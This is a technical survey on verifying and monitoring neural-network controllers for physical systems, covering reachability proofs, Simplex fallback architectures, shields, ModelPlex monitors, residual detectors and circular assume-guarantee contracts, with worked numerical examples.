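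The bounds should account for how the command depends on the state. Suppose the state x of the unstable plant is between −1 and 1, and ignore the disturbance. The next state is 1.2x − tanh(x), where 1.2x is at most 1.2 in size and tanh(x) at most 0.76. The two terms partly cancel, so the next state is at most 0.44 in size. A tool that treats them as independent has to allow a next state of up to 1.96, which makes the loop seem to diverge.

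Reachability analysis uses similar bounds to follow a set of starting states forward, one step at a time. A result for 50 steps doesn't cover the 51st, and a detector runs for hours. But if the set after some number of steps fits inside the starting set, the same sequence of sets also contains all later states. The union of these sets is therefore invariant, and the proof holds for a flight of any length.

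### How large a loop anyone can prove

Current tools handle loops with about six to eight state variables. The results below are the largest that three recent works could prove:

| Work | System | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Robot arm, 8 states | Never leaves a set, despite small disturbances | 9.5 hours |
| *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* | Quadrotor in a vertical plane, 6 states | Never leaves a set | 58 hours |
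| Akinwande and colleagues | Cruise control and attitude control, 6 states each | Meets its specification over 50 and 30 steps | 0.5 and 3.5 seconds |

Wei and colleagues train the policy and the Lyapunov function V together, then prove that V falls everywhere in a region except close to the target. They note that many earlier neural methods assumed exact dynamics without disturbances. A proof under that assumption would be of little use here, since the detector has a threshold only because disturbances exist. The new proofs allow only tiny disturbances. The force on the robot arm is at most 0.025 newtons, about the weight of 2.5 grams, and the wind changes the quadrotor's acceleration by at most 0.003 metres per second squared.

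Adding states lengthens verification more than adding layers to V, because each new state is another dimension along which the verifier may have to split its boxes. For a four-state cart that balances a pole, the main check took 13 seconds when V had two layers and 78 seconds when it had four. With two layers, the check took about eight minutes for six states and 9.5 hours for eight.

In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), the verifier checked only a thin band at the edge of the six-state quadrotor's set, where V lies between 0.2 and 0.20001. This is enough in continuous time because a state can leave a set only by crossing its edge. The check proves that the quadrotor stays in the set, which is all the contracts need, but not that it ever settles. A digital controller acts in steps, and the state could jump over the band between two of them,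 so in discrete time the check must cover the whole set.

For a quadrotor with 12 states, the same work provides only sampled evidence. More than a million simulated flights all converged, but longer searches often still found states that violate the Lyapunov condition. These violations make the proof fail, but they don't mean that any flight will fail, since V may be the wrong function.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compared six reachability analysis tools in *Closing the Loop*, using 12 standard problems over 10 to 50 steps. The specification holds in eight of the problems. Their own tool proved six of these, and no tool proved the other two, one of them a 12-state quadrotor. The two tools based on mixed-integer programming supported only four of the 12, mostly because they require ReLU networks. All the results are for a step-by-step approximation of the plant's differential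 equations, so a proof for the real machine also needs a bound on the approximation error.

A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the equations of a planar quadrotor with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. The whole formula then contains only one kind of nonlinearity, which makes it easier for the tools to handle. But a proof about this network applies to the quadrotor only with a bound on how far the two differ. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) instead makes the Lyapunov function V positive by design, which leaves fewer conditions to verify. It works in discrete time, as the detector's contracts do, but leaves systems with more states to future work.

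The helicopter's sensors measure only angles, but a policy also needs their rates of change to damp the motion. If the policy takes those rates from the observer, the loop contains six plant states and six estimates. None of these proofs covers 12 states, though the six plant states alone seem few enough.

The detector's proof can be used to avoid this problem. Its bound on the error e doesn't depend on the policy, so an engineer can establish it first without circular reasoning. The policy's input, x̂ = x − e, is then the true state plus a bounded disturbance, and the verifier only has to search over the plant's six states. Once the verifier has a bound on x, the bound on x̂ follows. This argument assumes that any fault stays within the size for which the error bound holds.

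The invariant set of a neural Lyapunov function is usually not an ellipsoid, so the engineer would enclose it in an ellipsoid or a box and write that enclosure into the code's contracts as an assumption. The assumption would be justified only if the neural network verifier is correct and the flight computer runs exactly the verified weights. Each time the policy is retrained, the engineer would need a new proof for the closed loop, but not for the error bound.

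### A residual for the network itself

Could a residual catch a wrong command directly, with the network as the monitored system? The monitor would have to predict the right command.

For a linear controller, *The system dynamics analysis, resilient and fault-tolerant control for cyber-physical systems* (2024) adds a second residual, which combines the input and the output according to the controller's own equation. It is meant to detect attacks on the signals between controller and plant, which the output residual alone can miss. For a neural policy, the counterpart of that equation is a second copy of the network. If the copy receives the same measurements and the two outputs differ, a memory error or an attacker has changed something. This comparison can't detect a bad decision by the policy itself, because the copy makes the same decision and the difference is zero.

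A simpler surrogate, such as a linear controller, need not repeat the network's mistakes, but its output also differs from the network's when the network is right. For the policy u = −tanh(x) and the surrogate u = −x, the difference is 0.04 at a state of 0.5 and 2.0 at a state of 3. A fixed threshold must be at least 2.0 to avoid false alarms at states up to 3. At a state of zero, where the correct command is zero, the policy could then wrongly output 1 or −1, the ends of its range, without triggering an alarm. Fitting the surrogate more closely to the network lowers the threshold, but the surrogate then also copies the network's errors. If an independent controller's output differs from the network's, the residual doesn't show which is wrong.

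Another possible reference is a record of normal behaviour. Jayasinghe and colleagues run their frozen policy on a fault-free robot and store the joint movements for each phase of its stride. They base the corrections on later deviations from this record. The record describes the robot and the policy together, so a deviation may come from either. Any mistake the policy made during the fault-free runs also counts as normal.

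The monitor can also record the network's activations, which are the outputs of its hidden neurons. A simple version stores each neuron's smallest and largest values during healthy runs and raises an alarm when too many neurons leave their ranges. Engineers can set this threshold using a separate set of recorded runs. Such a monitor can detect a broken sensor, damaged weights, or a situation unlike any in the record. But unfamiliar situations can be safe, and the monitor can miss dangerous ones that produce familiar activations. For example, if the hidden neurons always output zero and the final layer adds a constant 5, the activations never leave their recorded ranges, even as the plant's state climbs to 50.

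## Monitors that check the policy's actions

A policy that outputs 5 at every step escapes both a residual detector and a monitor of the network's activations. A check on the command itself stops it. Take the same plant,

x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) + u(k) + w(k), with |w| ≤ 0.1,

and suppose again that the machine breaks at 10. Before each command reaches the plant, the check computes the largest size the next state could have, |0.9x + u| + 0.1, and accepts the command only if this is below 10. From rest, it accepts the first two commands, which take the state to about 5 and 9.5. The third could take the state to 13.65, so the check sends 0 instead, and the state drops to about 8.6.

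The check treats the network as a black box, but it relies on a model of the plant, a measurement of the state and a safe replacement command. The replacement is easy to find for this plant because it settles on its own.

### The region from which a fallback can recover

In the unstable plant, x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) + u(k) + w(k), commands between −5 and 5 cannot stop the state from growing once it passes 25, and the worst disturbance lowers this limit to (5 − 0.1)/0.2 = 24.5. Suppose the machine breaks at 30 and the policy proposes 3 at a state of 20. The next state will be about 27, but even with a command of −5 at every later step, the state passes 30 six steps later. The check therefore has to keep the state within 24.5.

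The Simplex architecture, which control engineers developed in the 1990s to try out new controllers on dangerous machines, uses such a region to decide when to switch controllers. An untrusted controller normally drives the plant, and a decision module switches between it and a simpler fallback controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, call a state recoverable if the fallback can take over there and keep the plant safe from then on. The module switches to the fallback when the proposed command could take the plant out of the recoverable region in the next step. For a rover whose fallback controller applies the brakes, a state is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is further away than the braking distance, v²/(2a), plus a margin.

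To apply this rule, the module can simulate the proposed command or compute every state it could lead to. It can instead ignore the command and test whether the current state is so deep inside the region that no command could take it out in one step. This test takes less computation but is more restrictive. In the unstable plant, it would take control away from the policy at 16.2, because the next state could reach 1.2 × 16.2 + 5 + 0.1, or about 24.5. Testing the actual command leaves the policy in control up to 24.5, as long as its command pushes the state back hard enough there.

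*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* applies the idea to two real machines, a pendulum that a motor balances upright and a small rover. The pendulum's recoverable region is an ellipsoid, xᵀPx < 1, computed for a linear fallback controller. The fallback takes over when the state leaves the ellipsoid and returns control to the network once xᵀPx falls below 0.1. In the run shown in the paper, a push drove the pendulum towards instability while the network was in control, and the fallback brought it back.

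This monitor tests the current state instead of the proposed command, so one bad command could carry the pendulum out of the ellipsoid and beyond recovery. The researchers acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting the state one step ahead. They left the prediction out because timing was tight and the problem never occurred in their experiments. Omitting it seems to have saved little time, since a linear prediction would take about as many multiplications as computing xᵀPx, which took at most 0.4 microseconds in a 4-millisecond cycle.

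The rover drives down a 20-metre corridor. Its monitor sets three zones around an obstacle, limiting the speed to 1.5 metres per second in the outermost zone and 1 metre per second in the middle zone, and commanding a stop in the innermost. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor commanded a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's top speed to 2 metres per second, the limits took effect at several points and the rover still reached the end of the corridor. The paper describes individual runs, which show that the switching works on real hardware but don't measure how many accidents it prevents or how much time it adds.

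### Returning control to the network

In the original Simplex design, the fallback kept control until a person switched the untrusted controller back on. Neural Simplex retrains the network while the fallback is in control, then returns control automatically. During retraining, the system simulates the network's commands instead of sending them to the plant, and gives the network a large penalty for any command that would have taken the plant out of the recoverable region.

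The condition for returning control is stricter than the condition for taking it away, so the two controllers don't constantly alternate. In a simulation with a small rover at full speed, the fallback takes over when the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres. It returns control when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away.

Phan and colleagues started this rover from 10,000 random positions. The fallback took over in 456 runs and drove for about 71,000 time steps, an average of 156 per affected run. They then tested the network alone from 1,000 starting positions, before and after the retraining. The number of times it reached a point where the monitor would have stepped in fell from 100 to 8, and the number of runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million extra steps of ordinary training helped less. These figures don't measure how much the interventions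 delayed the rover.

In another simulation, an artificial pancreas gives insulin to a patient with diabetes. A controller cannot remove insulin once it has been given, so the fallback can only switch off the pump. A deliberately undertrained network made an unrecoverable decision in each of 1,000 test runs, but made none after 61 updates.

The retraining works because the network learns from its own rejected commands. On a simulated inverted pendulum, Phan and colleagues compared this with the more obvious method of training the network on the safe replacements. When tested without the monitor, networks trained on the replacements made an unrecoverable decision in all 1,000 runs, while networks penalized for their rejected commands made none.

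### A stored plan instead of a verified fallback

Proving that a fallback is safe can be difficult, especially for a nonlinear plant. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, drop this requirement. Their fallback can be another neural network, and it can be wrong. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The policy proposes a command.
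2. The fallback extends it into a plan that begins with this command and ends somewhere safe, for example at a standstill.
3. The decision module checks the plan against a model of the plant. If the plan is safe, including after its last command, it replaces the stored plan.
4. The plant executes the next command of the stored plan.

If the new plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the plant continues with the old plan. The safety proof is a short induction. The system starts with a safe plan, what remains of a safe plan is still safe, and only another safe plan can replace it.

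A module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second one. They show that the monitor never overrules the policy if every command from the policy is recoverable, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

In a simulated test of the method, 12 robots crossed a circle at the same time. The module rejected 10 proposals, and all the robots arrived. The smallest distance between any two was 1.724, just above the required 1.7. In a second simulation, F-16 aircraft flew towards the centre of a circle with a required separation of 1,500 feet. The fallback consisted of neural networks from a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for two aircraft.

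| Aircraft | Smallest separation, networks alone | Smallest separation, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both versions kept the required distance, but the networks alone caused much wider detours. The monitor therefore interfered less with the mission.

The drawback is computing time. The simulator runs about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so simulating a minute of flight for 15 aircraft, one after another, would take about 16 seconds. The system chooses a new command every two seconds. A late result doesn't endanger the aircraft, because they follow the stored plan, but it reduces the policy's influence. The aircraft check also simulates only one future, without disturbances. For seven robots with small disturbances, Mehmood and colleagues computed the whole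 set of possible futures in about two milliseconds.

### Shields as games against the environment

If a model has a finite number of states, a computer can find the recoverable region without starting from a particular fallback. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes this search as a game. The policy chooses an action, the environment chooses how the plant responds, and the policy loses if the plant ever reaches an unsafe state.

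The algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states. For example, a car approaches a wall on a road divided into cells. At each step, it raises its speed by 1, lowers it by 1 or keeps it, and then moves that many cells. With no cells left and a speed of 2, the car crashes whatever it does, so the algorithm marks this state as dangerous. With 2 cells left and a speed of 3, braking leads to the first marked state and any other action crashes the car, so a second round marks this state too. A third round marks the state with 5 cells left and a speed of 4. With 6 cells left at that speed, the car can slow to 3, then 2, then 1, and stop right at the wall, so that state is safe. The algorithm ends when a round marks no new states.

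In an unpredictable environment, the rule is stricter, and a state is dangerous if every action could lead to a dangerous state, depending on how the environment responds. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, a drone in a cell next to a building can fly north or east, but the wind can push it into the building either way. The shield therefore has to keep the drone out of that cell.

A shield permits every action that leads only to safe states. It can give the policy a list of these actions before the policy chooses, or it can inspect the chosen action and replace it if necessary. With the list, the policy makes the final decision, but the learning algorithm must be able to handle forbidden actions. Replacement works with any policy. Könighofer and colleagues advise assigning the reward during training to the replacement, since that is the action the plant carried out. This is reasonable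 if the shield stays in place after training, but the pendulum experiment shows the risk of removing it.

The computing time grows in proportion to the size of the model, and current methods can handle billions of states. A model of continuous motion can exceed that limit, since dividing each of the helicopter's six state variables into 100 levels gives a trillion states. Designers can often shrink the model by leaving out anything irrelevant to safety, such as a drone's destination.

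Sometimes no action is entirely safe, and the shield has to accept a small risk. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate a trap here. The limit is a 10 per cent risk over four steps, and one action carries a 10 per cent risk each time. Taking it once is acceptable. But a shield that only looks ahead from the current state permits it at every step, because the policy could still choose the safe action from then on. A policy that takes the risky action all four times faces a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. (The probabilities here are part of a known model. Estimating them from recorded runs requires a different kind of guarantee.)

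### Deriving the monitor from a proof

ModelPlex, Mitsch and Platzer's method, doesn't need a finite model. It starts from a proof in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that contain both differential equations and ordinary instructions. For the water tank, the program repeats three steps: choose any flow f between −1 and (m − x)/ε, reset a clock, and let the level x change at rate f for at most ε seconds. The theorem is that every run of this program keeps the level between 0 and m. Since the program allows any f in this range, the theorem covers every controller that stays within it, including a neural network.

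The real tank may behave differently from the program. ModelPlex therefore asks whether some run of the program leads from the previous measurements to the current ones. Let x be the previous level, and let x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ be the new level, the flow and the elapsed time. The prover replaces the differential equation with its solution, x + f t, and puts the recorded values in place of the unknown flow and duration. It can't complete the proof, because the answer depends on the measurements. The conditions it is left with form the monitor:

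−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε

x⁺ = x + f⁺ t⁺

0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε, x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0

The model monitor checks whether each pair of successive measurements satisfies these conditions. If every pair does, the tank's history is a run of the program, and the theorem guarantees that each measured level is safe.

The model monitor also checks the timing. Suppose the tank holds 9 of its 10 litres, ε is 2 seconds and the flow is 0.5 litres per second, but the controller runs late, after 2.5 seconds. An observer that uses the elapsed time predicts a level of 10.25 litres, and the sensor reads the same, so the residual is zero. The model monitor reports a violation because 2.5 exceeds ε, but the tank has already overflowed by then.

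The prover obtains the controller monitor by skipping the differential equation, which leaves essentially the condition on the flow. Mitsch and Platzer add a third check, the prediction monitor, for plants that deviate from the model by a limited amount. If the real flow can exceed the commanded flow by up to δ, the worst level after ε seconds is x + (f + δ)ε. With δ = 0.05, the largest safe flow in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.45.

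In their simulation, the controller runs every two seconds. At 4 seconds, the controller monitor rejects an unsafe flow and the fallback drains the tank. An unexpected inflow begins at 12 seconds. The model monitor detects it at 14 seconds, while the controller monitor never reacts to it. The inflow is small enough for the fallback to keep the level safe.

A real tank won't satisfy the equation for x⁺ exactly, so the designer can include sensor errors and disturbances in the model and prove safety for that version. The monitor then accepts a measurement if some permitted combination of errors explains it. Mitsch and Platzer evaluate the monitor with intervals guaranteed to contain the true values, so rounding can cause a false alarm but not a missed violation.

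Their newer tool derived controller monitors for the tank, a cruise control, a speed-limit system and a robot in less than 24 seconds each. The monitor formulas contain between 12 and 163 operations. Model monitors are harder to derive. An older tool needed manual help and produced one with 19,850 operations for the speed-limit system. The proof covers only the formula, so someone still has to show that the C code evaluates it correctly, for instance with a contract.

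### One observed step compared with a residual

A model monitor and a residual detector both compare the plant with a model, but the monitor considers only one step at a time. For the stable scalar plant with an exact sensor, it tests

|y(k+1) − 0.9 y(k) − u(k)| ≤ 0.1.

An observer with a gain of 0.9 is certain to detect a one-step fault larger than 0.2, compared with 0.333 for a gain of 0.5.

With sensor noise, the observer is guaranteed to detect smaller lasting faults than the model monitor, the reverse of the noise-free case. If each reading can be wrong by 0.05, the model monitor has to allow for errors in two readings, which raises its limit to 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.045 = 0.195. A constant fault is then certain to trigger its alarm eventually only if the fault exceeds 0.30. For the observer with a gain of 0.5, which uses many past readings, the fault only has to exceed 0.26.

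Hidden variables matter more, because ModelPlex needs a value for every variable that the model changes. In the earlier plant with two states and a sensor only on the first, x₁(k+1) = 0.5 x₁(k) + x₂(k). A monitor that accepts a step whenever some value of x₂ explains it would accept every step, because x₂(k) = x₁(k+1) − 0.5 x₁(k) always does. An observer can do better because it carries its estimate of x₂ from one step to the next. On the helicopter, a model monitor would have to take the angles' rates of change from an observer and allow for the error in those estimates.

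A model monitor supports a stronger conclusion than a residual detector does. If all the monitor's checks succeed, the safety theorem applies to the machine's actual history. A residual below its threshold only bounds the combined size of the disturbance and the fault.

### Checking the network before deployment

A controller monitor is a formula about a state and a command, so it can also serve as a specification for the network. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use it this way in their VerSAILLE method. A network verifier searches the invariant set from the safety proof for a state where the network's command violates the monitor. If no such state exists, the proof already covers the network, and the plant in the model stays safe for an unlimited time. For the policy u = −tanh(x) on the unstable plant, the verifier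 would only have to check the one-step bound that makes the interval from −4.4 to 4.4 invariant. It doesn't have to follow the plant through time, as reachability analysis does.

Physics often makes these formulas nonlinear (braking distance, for example, grows with the square of speed), but common network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues approximate each curve with straight pieces, pass the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier, and check every apparent violation against the exact formula. Without this check, one of their proofs would have failed because of violations that existed only in the approximation.

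The main test uses networks that advise pilots on how to avoid a vertical collision. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 neurons, and there is a separate network for each of eight previous advisories. For intruders in level flight, the tool proved the networks that follow "do not climb" and "do not descend" safe in less than half an hour each. The other six were unsafe. For each of these, the tool took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours to list all the unsafe regions and found between 5,259 and 49,428 of them. In one example, the network reverses an earlier advisory to climb, and a near collision follows six seconds later.

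The two proofs don't cover cases where the network reports no conflict, and a partial search with climbing or descending intruders found unsafe advisories from these two networks as well. Teuber and colleagues verified no networks larger than these, which have 270 neurons. In a smaller study, a network steered a simulated airship very well on average, but the verifier showed that unlikely gusts made it unsafe in large parts of its input space.

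A network that passes needs no runtime check on its commands until someone retrains it. If a network fails, a fallback has to take over in the regions listed as unsafe.

### A theorem about the whole arrangement

VerSAILLE needs access to the network's weights. Researchers at NASA instead proved a general rule for Simplex systems that works with an unknown controller. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, state it in PVS, the theorem prover from the helicopter's proof chain. The engineer defines a safety property, a condition under which the untrusted controller may act, and a handover property that the fallback needs when it takes over. The rule then asks for three proofs:

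- At the start, the system is safe, and either the condition or the handover property holds.
- The system stays safe while the untrusted controller acts, including the time until the next check. If the condition no longer holds by then, the handover property does.
- From any state with the handover property, the fallback keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

In an example from Slagel and colleagues, a vehicle has to stop at a set distance from a wall, and the proof uses only an upper limit on the untrusted controller's acceleration. They report that, while working on the proof, they discovered how often the monitor has to run.

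A follow-up by Slagel, White and colleagues, *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, adds rules for returning control and applies them to three drone scenarios. In one, a fixed-wing drone flies freely inside a circle. If it leaves the circle, the fallback turns it until it faces the centre and then flies it straight back. The proof requires a safety zone around the circle that is at least as wide as the distance flown between two checks plus twice the turning radius. It also requires a minimum size for the circle, because if the circle is too small, the drone's turn could enclose the centre and the drone would never face it.

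The rule for returning to the untrusted controller's operating condition is weaker than the safety rule because it shows that at least one run of the fallback reaches that condition, not that every run does.

### When the model or the fallback is wrong

All these methods rely on a model of the plant, and most also rely on a fallback. A single fault can invalidate both. Suppose the actuator of the unstable plant delivers only 30 per cent of its command. The strongest push is then 1.5 instead of 5, and the recoverable region shrinks from 24.5 to (1.5 − 0.1)/0.2 = 7. The check still uses the old model, so it lets the policy take the state to 20. If the fallback takes over there, the state keeps growing even at full push.

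Mehmood and colleagues reply that the requirement is not overly burdensome, because conventional control design also assumes an accurate model. That argument doesn't cover the case where the actuator has failed. Their stored plans remove the need to trust the fallback's logic, but the plans still depend on the model because the module uses it to check them.

Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that a shield can't prevent a danger that its model leaves out. For sensors and actuators that fail rarely, they recommend including the failures and their probabilities in the model. If there is no safe action, no shield exists, and they advise lowering the safety requirement where possible.

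Most of the experiments don't address this problem. In the artificial pancreas, for example, the simulated patient follows the same linear model that the monitor uses, so the results don't show what happens when a real patient responds differently. Phan and colleagues leave such deviations to future work. The team that used a real pendulum did vary the parameters of its model by 5 per cent. They simulated the fallback from many points on the edge of the ellipsoid and found none from which it failed, though they note that sampling can't provide a guarantee.

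Mitsch and Platzer give the most complete answer. Their prediction monitor allows for deviations up to a known size, and their model monitor detects when the plant no longer behaves as the model predicts. They write that if the deviation has no known limit, no method can guarantee safety, and the fallback can only reduce the danger as early as possible.

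## Combining a residual detector with an action check

The stable scalar plant can use both kinds of monitor at once. An observer raises an alarm when its residual exceeds 0.167, and an action check replaces any command that could take the state to 10, where the machine breaks. Each monitor relies on a bound that its own code doesn't enforce. The check needs a bound on the model mismatch, m(k) = w(k) + f(k). The detector needs a bound on the state, because its rounding margin holds only for numbers below 100 and many linear models are accurate only near one operating point.

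But each can supply what the other lacks, since the check keeps the state below 10 and the detector limits the mismatch. By the error equation, the mismatch in the step between two successive residuals is r(k+1) − 0.4 r(k), so if neither residual exceeds the threshold of 0.167, the mismatch was at most 1.4 × 0.167 = 0.233.

### Why the argument is not circular

Stated this way, the argument is circular. The bound on the state depends on the bound on the mismatch, which we trust because the state is bounded. Each bound follows from the other, but both could be false.

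In continuous time, two variables can leave zero together, with neither going first, even though each stays at zero as long as the other does. Suppose x grows at the rate 2√|y| and y at the rate 2√|x|, both starting from zero. If either stays at zero, so does the other, but x = y = t² also solves both equations. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) warns that circular implications don't directly prove that interconnected systems stay in their safe sets. It points to a counterexample of this type, in which the rates of change are not Lipschitz (the slope of a square root is infinite at zero).

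Any failure in a digital loop has a first step at which it occurs, and that is enough to repair the argument. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, require a component's guarantee to hold at least one step longer than its assumption. Under the more obvious contract, "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee", a component can break its guarantee first and still satisfy the contract if the assumption fails later. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) makes a similar distinction between weak and strong contracts. The weak form suffices when one component feeds the next in a chain, but a feedback loop generally needs the strong form.

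For the scalar plant, the two contracts are:

```
Detector, at step k
  requires  |x(j)| < 10 for every j <= k
  ensures   no alarm at k-1 or k  ==>  |m(k-1)| <= 0.233

Action check, at step k
  requires  |x(k)| < 10  and  |m(k)| <= M
  ensures   |0.9*x(k) + u(k)| < 10 - M,  so that |x(k+1)| < 10
```

If M is at most 1, the check can always keep the state below 10, because a command of 0 takes any state below 10 to below 9. Suppose the state has stayed below 10 up to step k without an alarm. Then the detector's precondition holds, so m(k−1) was at most 0.233. If that also yields a bound M on m(k), the check keeps x(k+1) below 10, which is what the detector requires at step k+1. Each inference uses only facts about earlier steps, and since the first step has none, its bound must be assumed.

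### The step that no residual covers yet

The weak link is the "if". The detector bounds m(k−1), and the check needs m(k).

Suppose the engineer carries the old bound forward and sets M to 0.233. The check then has to keep 0.9x + u within 9.767. The policy proposes a command that brings this sum to 9.7, and a fault raises the mismatch to 0.5 in the same step. The state reaches 10.2 and the machine breaks. The next residual is at least 0.433, so the alarm goes off, but one step too late. A mismatch of 0.5 can act once before any alarm, so to tolerate it the check has to keep 0.9x + u within 9.5.

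The absence of an alarm therefore certifies only the last step, and checking the next one requires an assumed limit on sudden faults. If we assume the mismatch never exceeds 0.5, then M is 0.5 and the one-step check doesn't need the detector. If we assume instead that the mismatch grows by at most 0.05 per step, the detector helps, because M falls to 0.283 and the check's limit rises to 9.717. In this second case, the program can reduce M further by computing r(k+1) − 0.4 r(k), which equals the last mismatch.

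With an absolute limit, the detector still helps a check that approves several commands in advance. Take x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + m(k) and a gain of 0.6, which gives the same error equation and threshold. Without a detector, the check on a five-command plan has to allow for five mismatches of 0.5, or 2.5 in total. With a detector that cancels the plan at the first alarm, only the last mismatch can be that large. The four before it can total at most 0.533 without an alarm. The first can contribute 0.233 if the residual swings from −0.167 to 0.167, and each of the next three can then contribute 0.1. The margin falls to 1.03, plus whatever room the fallback needs.

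A figure like 0.5 for M is hard to derive. In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby considers flight controllers that adapt to damage and writes that it is "almost impossible to state useful damage assumptions". His example is the loss of any part of one flight surface, which leaves open whether the part came off cleanly or is flapping. For the scalar plant, the physical limit is too large to be useful. An actuator with a range from −5 to 5 that jams at the wrong end differs from its command by up to 10, and with M at 10 the check would have to reject every command. An engineer who picks 0.5 has therefore decided not to cover a jammed actuator, and the contract should make that explicit.

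### States that the sensors do not show

Sensor noise loosens the bound. If each reading can be off by 0.05, the threshold is 0.258, and two residuals that raise no alarm show only that the mismatch was at most 0.457. The action check also uses a state reading that can be off by 0.05. Even if the next mismatch is no larger than the last, the limit on 0.9y + u drops to about 9.5.

The problem is worse for hidden states. In the earlier plant with two states and a sensor on the first, a gain of 0.5 on the first state makes the next residual equal to e₂(k) + f(k), the hidden error plus the fault. If the detector raises no alarm, this sum is bounded, but neither term is bounded on its own. Under the growing fault that this plant's sensor can't detect, a check that guards the second state would therefore use an estimate that gets steadily worse. If we assume that f is limited to 0.1 and the observer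 leaves the second state uncorrected, the hidden error settles within 0.125. That bound follows from the assumption and the model, and would be the same without monitoring the residual.

The fallback has the same limitation because it also acts on an estimate. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) therefore designs a fallback whose safe set stays invariant when the fallback receives measured outputs and an imperfect state estimate.

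### From the fault to the first useful command

After an alarm, the outcome depends on how much time has passed and how far the plant has moved. In the scalar example, a fault above 0.333 triggers the alarm within one step, while a constant fault of 0.201 can take six steps if the disturbance opposes it. Detection is therefore slow only for small faults, which do little harm before they are detected.

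*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects the plant only from faults in the complex controller. If the operating system crashes and stops the fallback or the decision module, the plant is unprotected until the computer recovers.

Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint*, treat this as a time budget. They assume an attacker can send any permitted command to the actuators, and they count how many control cycles the system spends corrupted and how many it spends restoring itself. An architecture called BFT++ spends at most two cycles in each state, so the plant must tolerate up to four disrupted cycles. In the system described in *Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), the backup survives because it receives each input late,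 through a queue, and can discard an input that has just crashed the main controller. The plant has to rely on its inertia during the interruption.

We can calculate whether inertia suffices. The unstable plant follows x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) + u(k) + m(k), with commands up to 5 and mismatch up to 0.5. Suppose the computer crashes and leaves the maximum command of 5 applied in the wrong direction until the fallback acts.

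| Steps before the fallback acts | Largest state from which it can still recover |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22.5 |
| 1 | 14.2 |
| 2 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 |
| 4 | None |

This plant could not use BFT++ at one cycle per step. A controller that ran ten times as often would lose much less in four cycles, because the plant would move less in each cycle. For this reason, Al Maruf and colleagues compute the control policy and the permitted times together. They apply their method to adaptive cruise control.

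### A fallback that meets a broken machine

Engineers usually prove the fallback for a healthy plant, and a residual alarm means that the plant may no longer be healthy.

Sometimes this does no harm. In the stable plant, the fallback u = −0.9x cancels the state in one step, apart from mismatch. If the actuator delivers only 30 per cent of its command, the next state is 0.9x − 0.27x = 0.63x, which still converges. In a plant that doubles the state at each step without control, the fallback u = −2x works just as well when the actuator is healthy. At 30 per cent strength, however, the next state is 2x − 0.6x = 1.4x, so a state that starts at 1 passes 10 in seven steps, even with the fallback in control throughout.

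A stronger fallback does not solve this, because no single gain works for both the healthy and the weakened plant. With u = −Kx, the healthy plant converges only if K is between 1 and 3, and the weakened one only if K is between 3.33 and 10. A fallback tuned for the weakened actuator would therefore destabilise a healthy machine after a false alarm. (A gain just below 3 works for every actuator strength above one third, so 30 per cent is only slightly too weak.) For a severe loss, the system needs an estimate of the fault, or a fallback that learns one, as well as an alarm. *SL1-Simplex* (2020) uses a learning fallback for self-driving cars. When the car leaves its safety envelope or a measure of uncertainty crosses a threshold, the fallback relearns its vehicle model from recent data.

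The alternative is to allow for the fault from the beginning. Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (*Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, 2026) note that a safety filter can mispredict the fallback's path when the plant has unknown parameters, including those of the actuators. They tighten the safety conditions to cover the possible error and prove that the system stays safe for parameters within the assumed range.

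Tightening the action check to allow for actuator loss leaves the policy much less room to operate. In the unstable plant, an actuator at 30 per cent strength shrinks the recoverable region from 24.5 to 7. If the loss can happen suddenly, the check has to keep the state within 7 at all times, and the detector can't be used to loosen that limit because its alarm would come too late. If the actuator weakens over many steps, the detector can pick up the loss, and the check can shrink the region as the strength falls. This works only while the policy sends commands large enough to reveal the loss.

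### Deadlines for recovery

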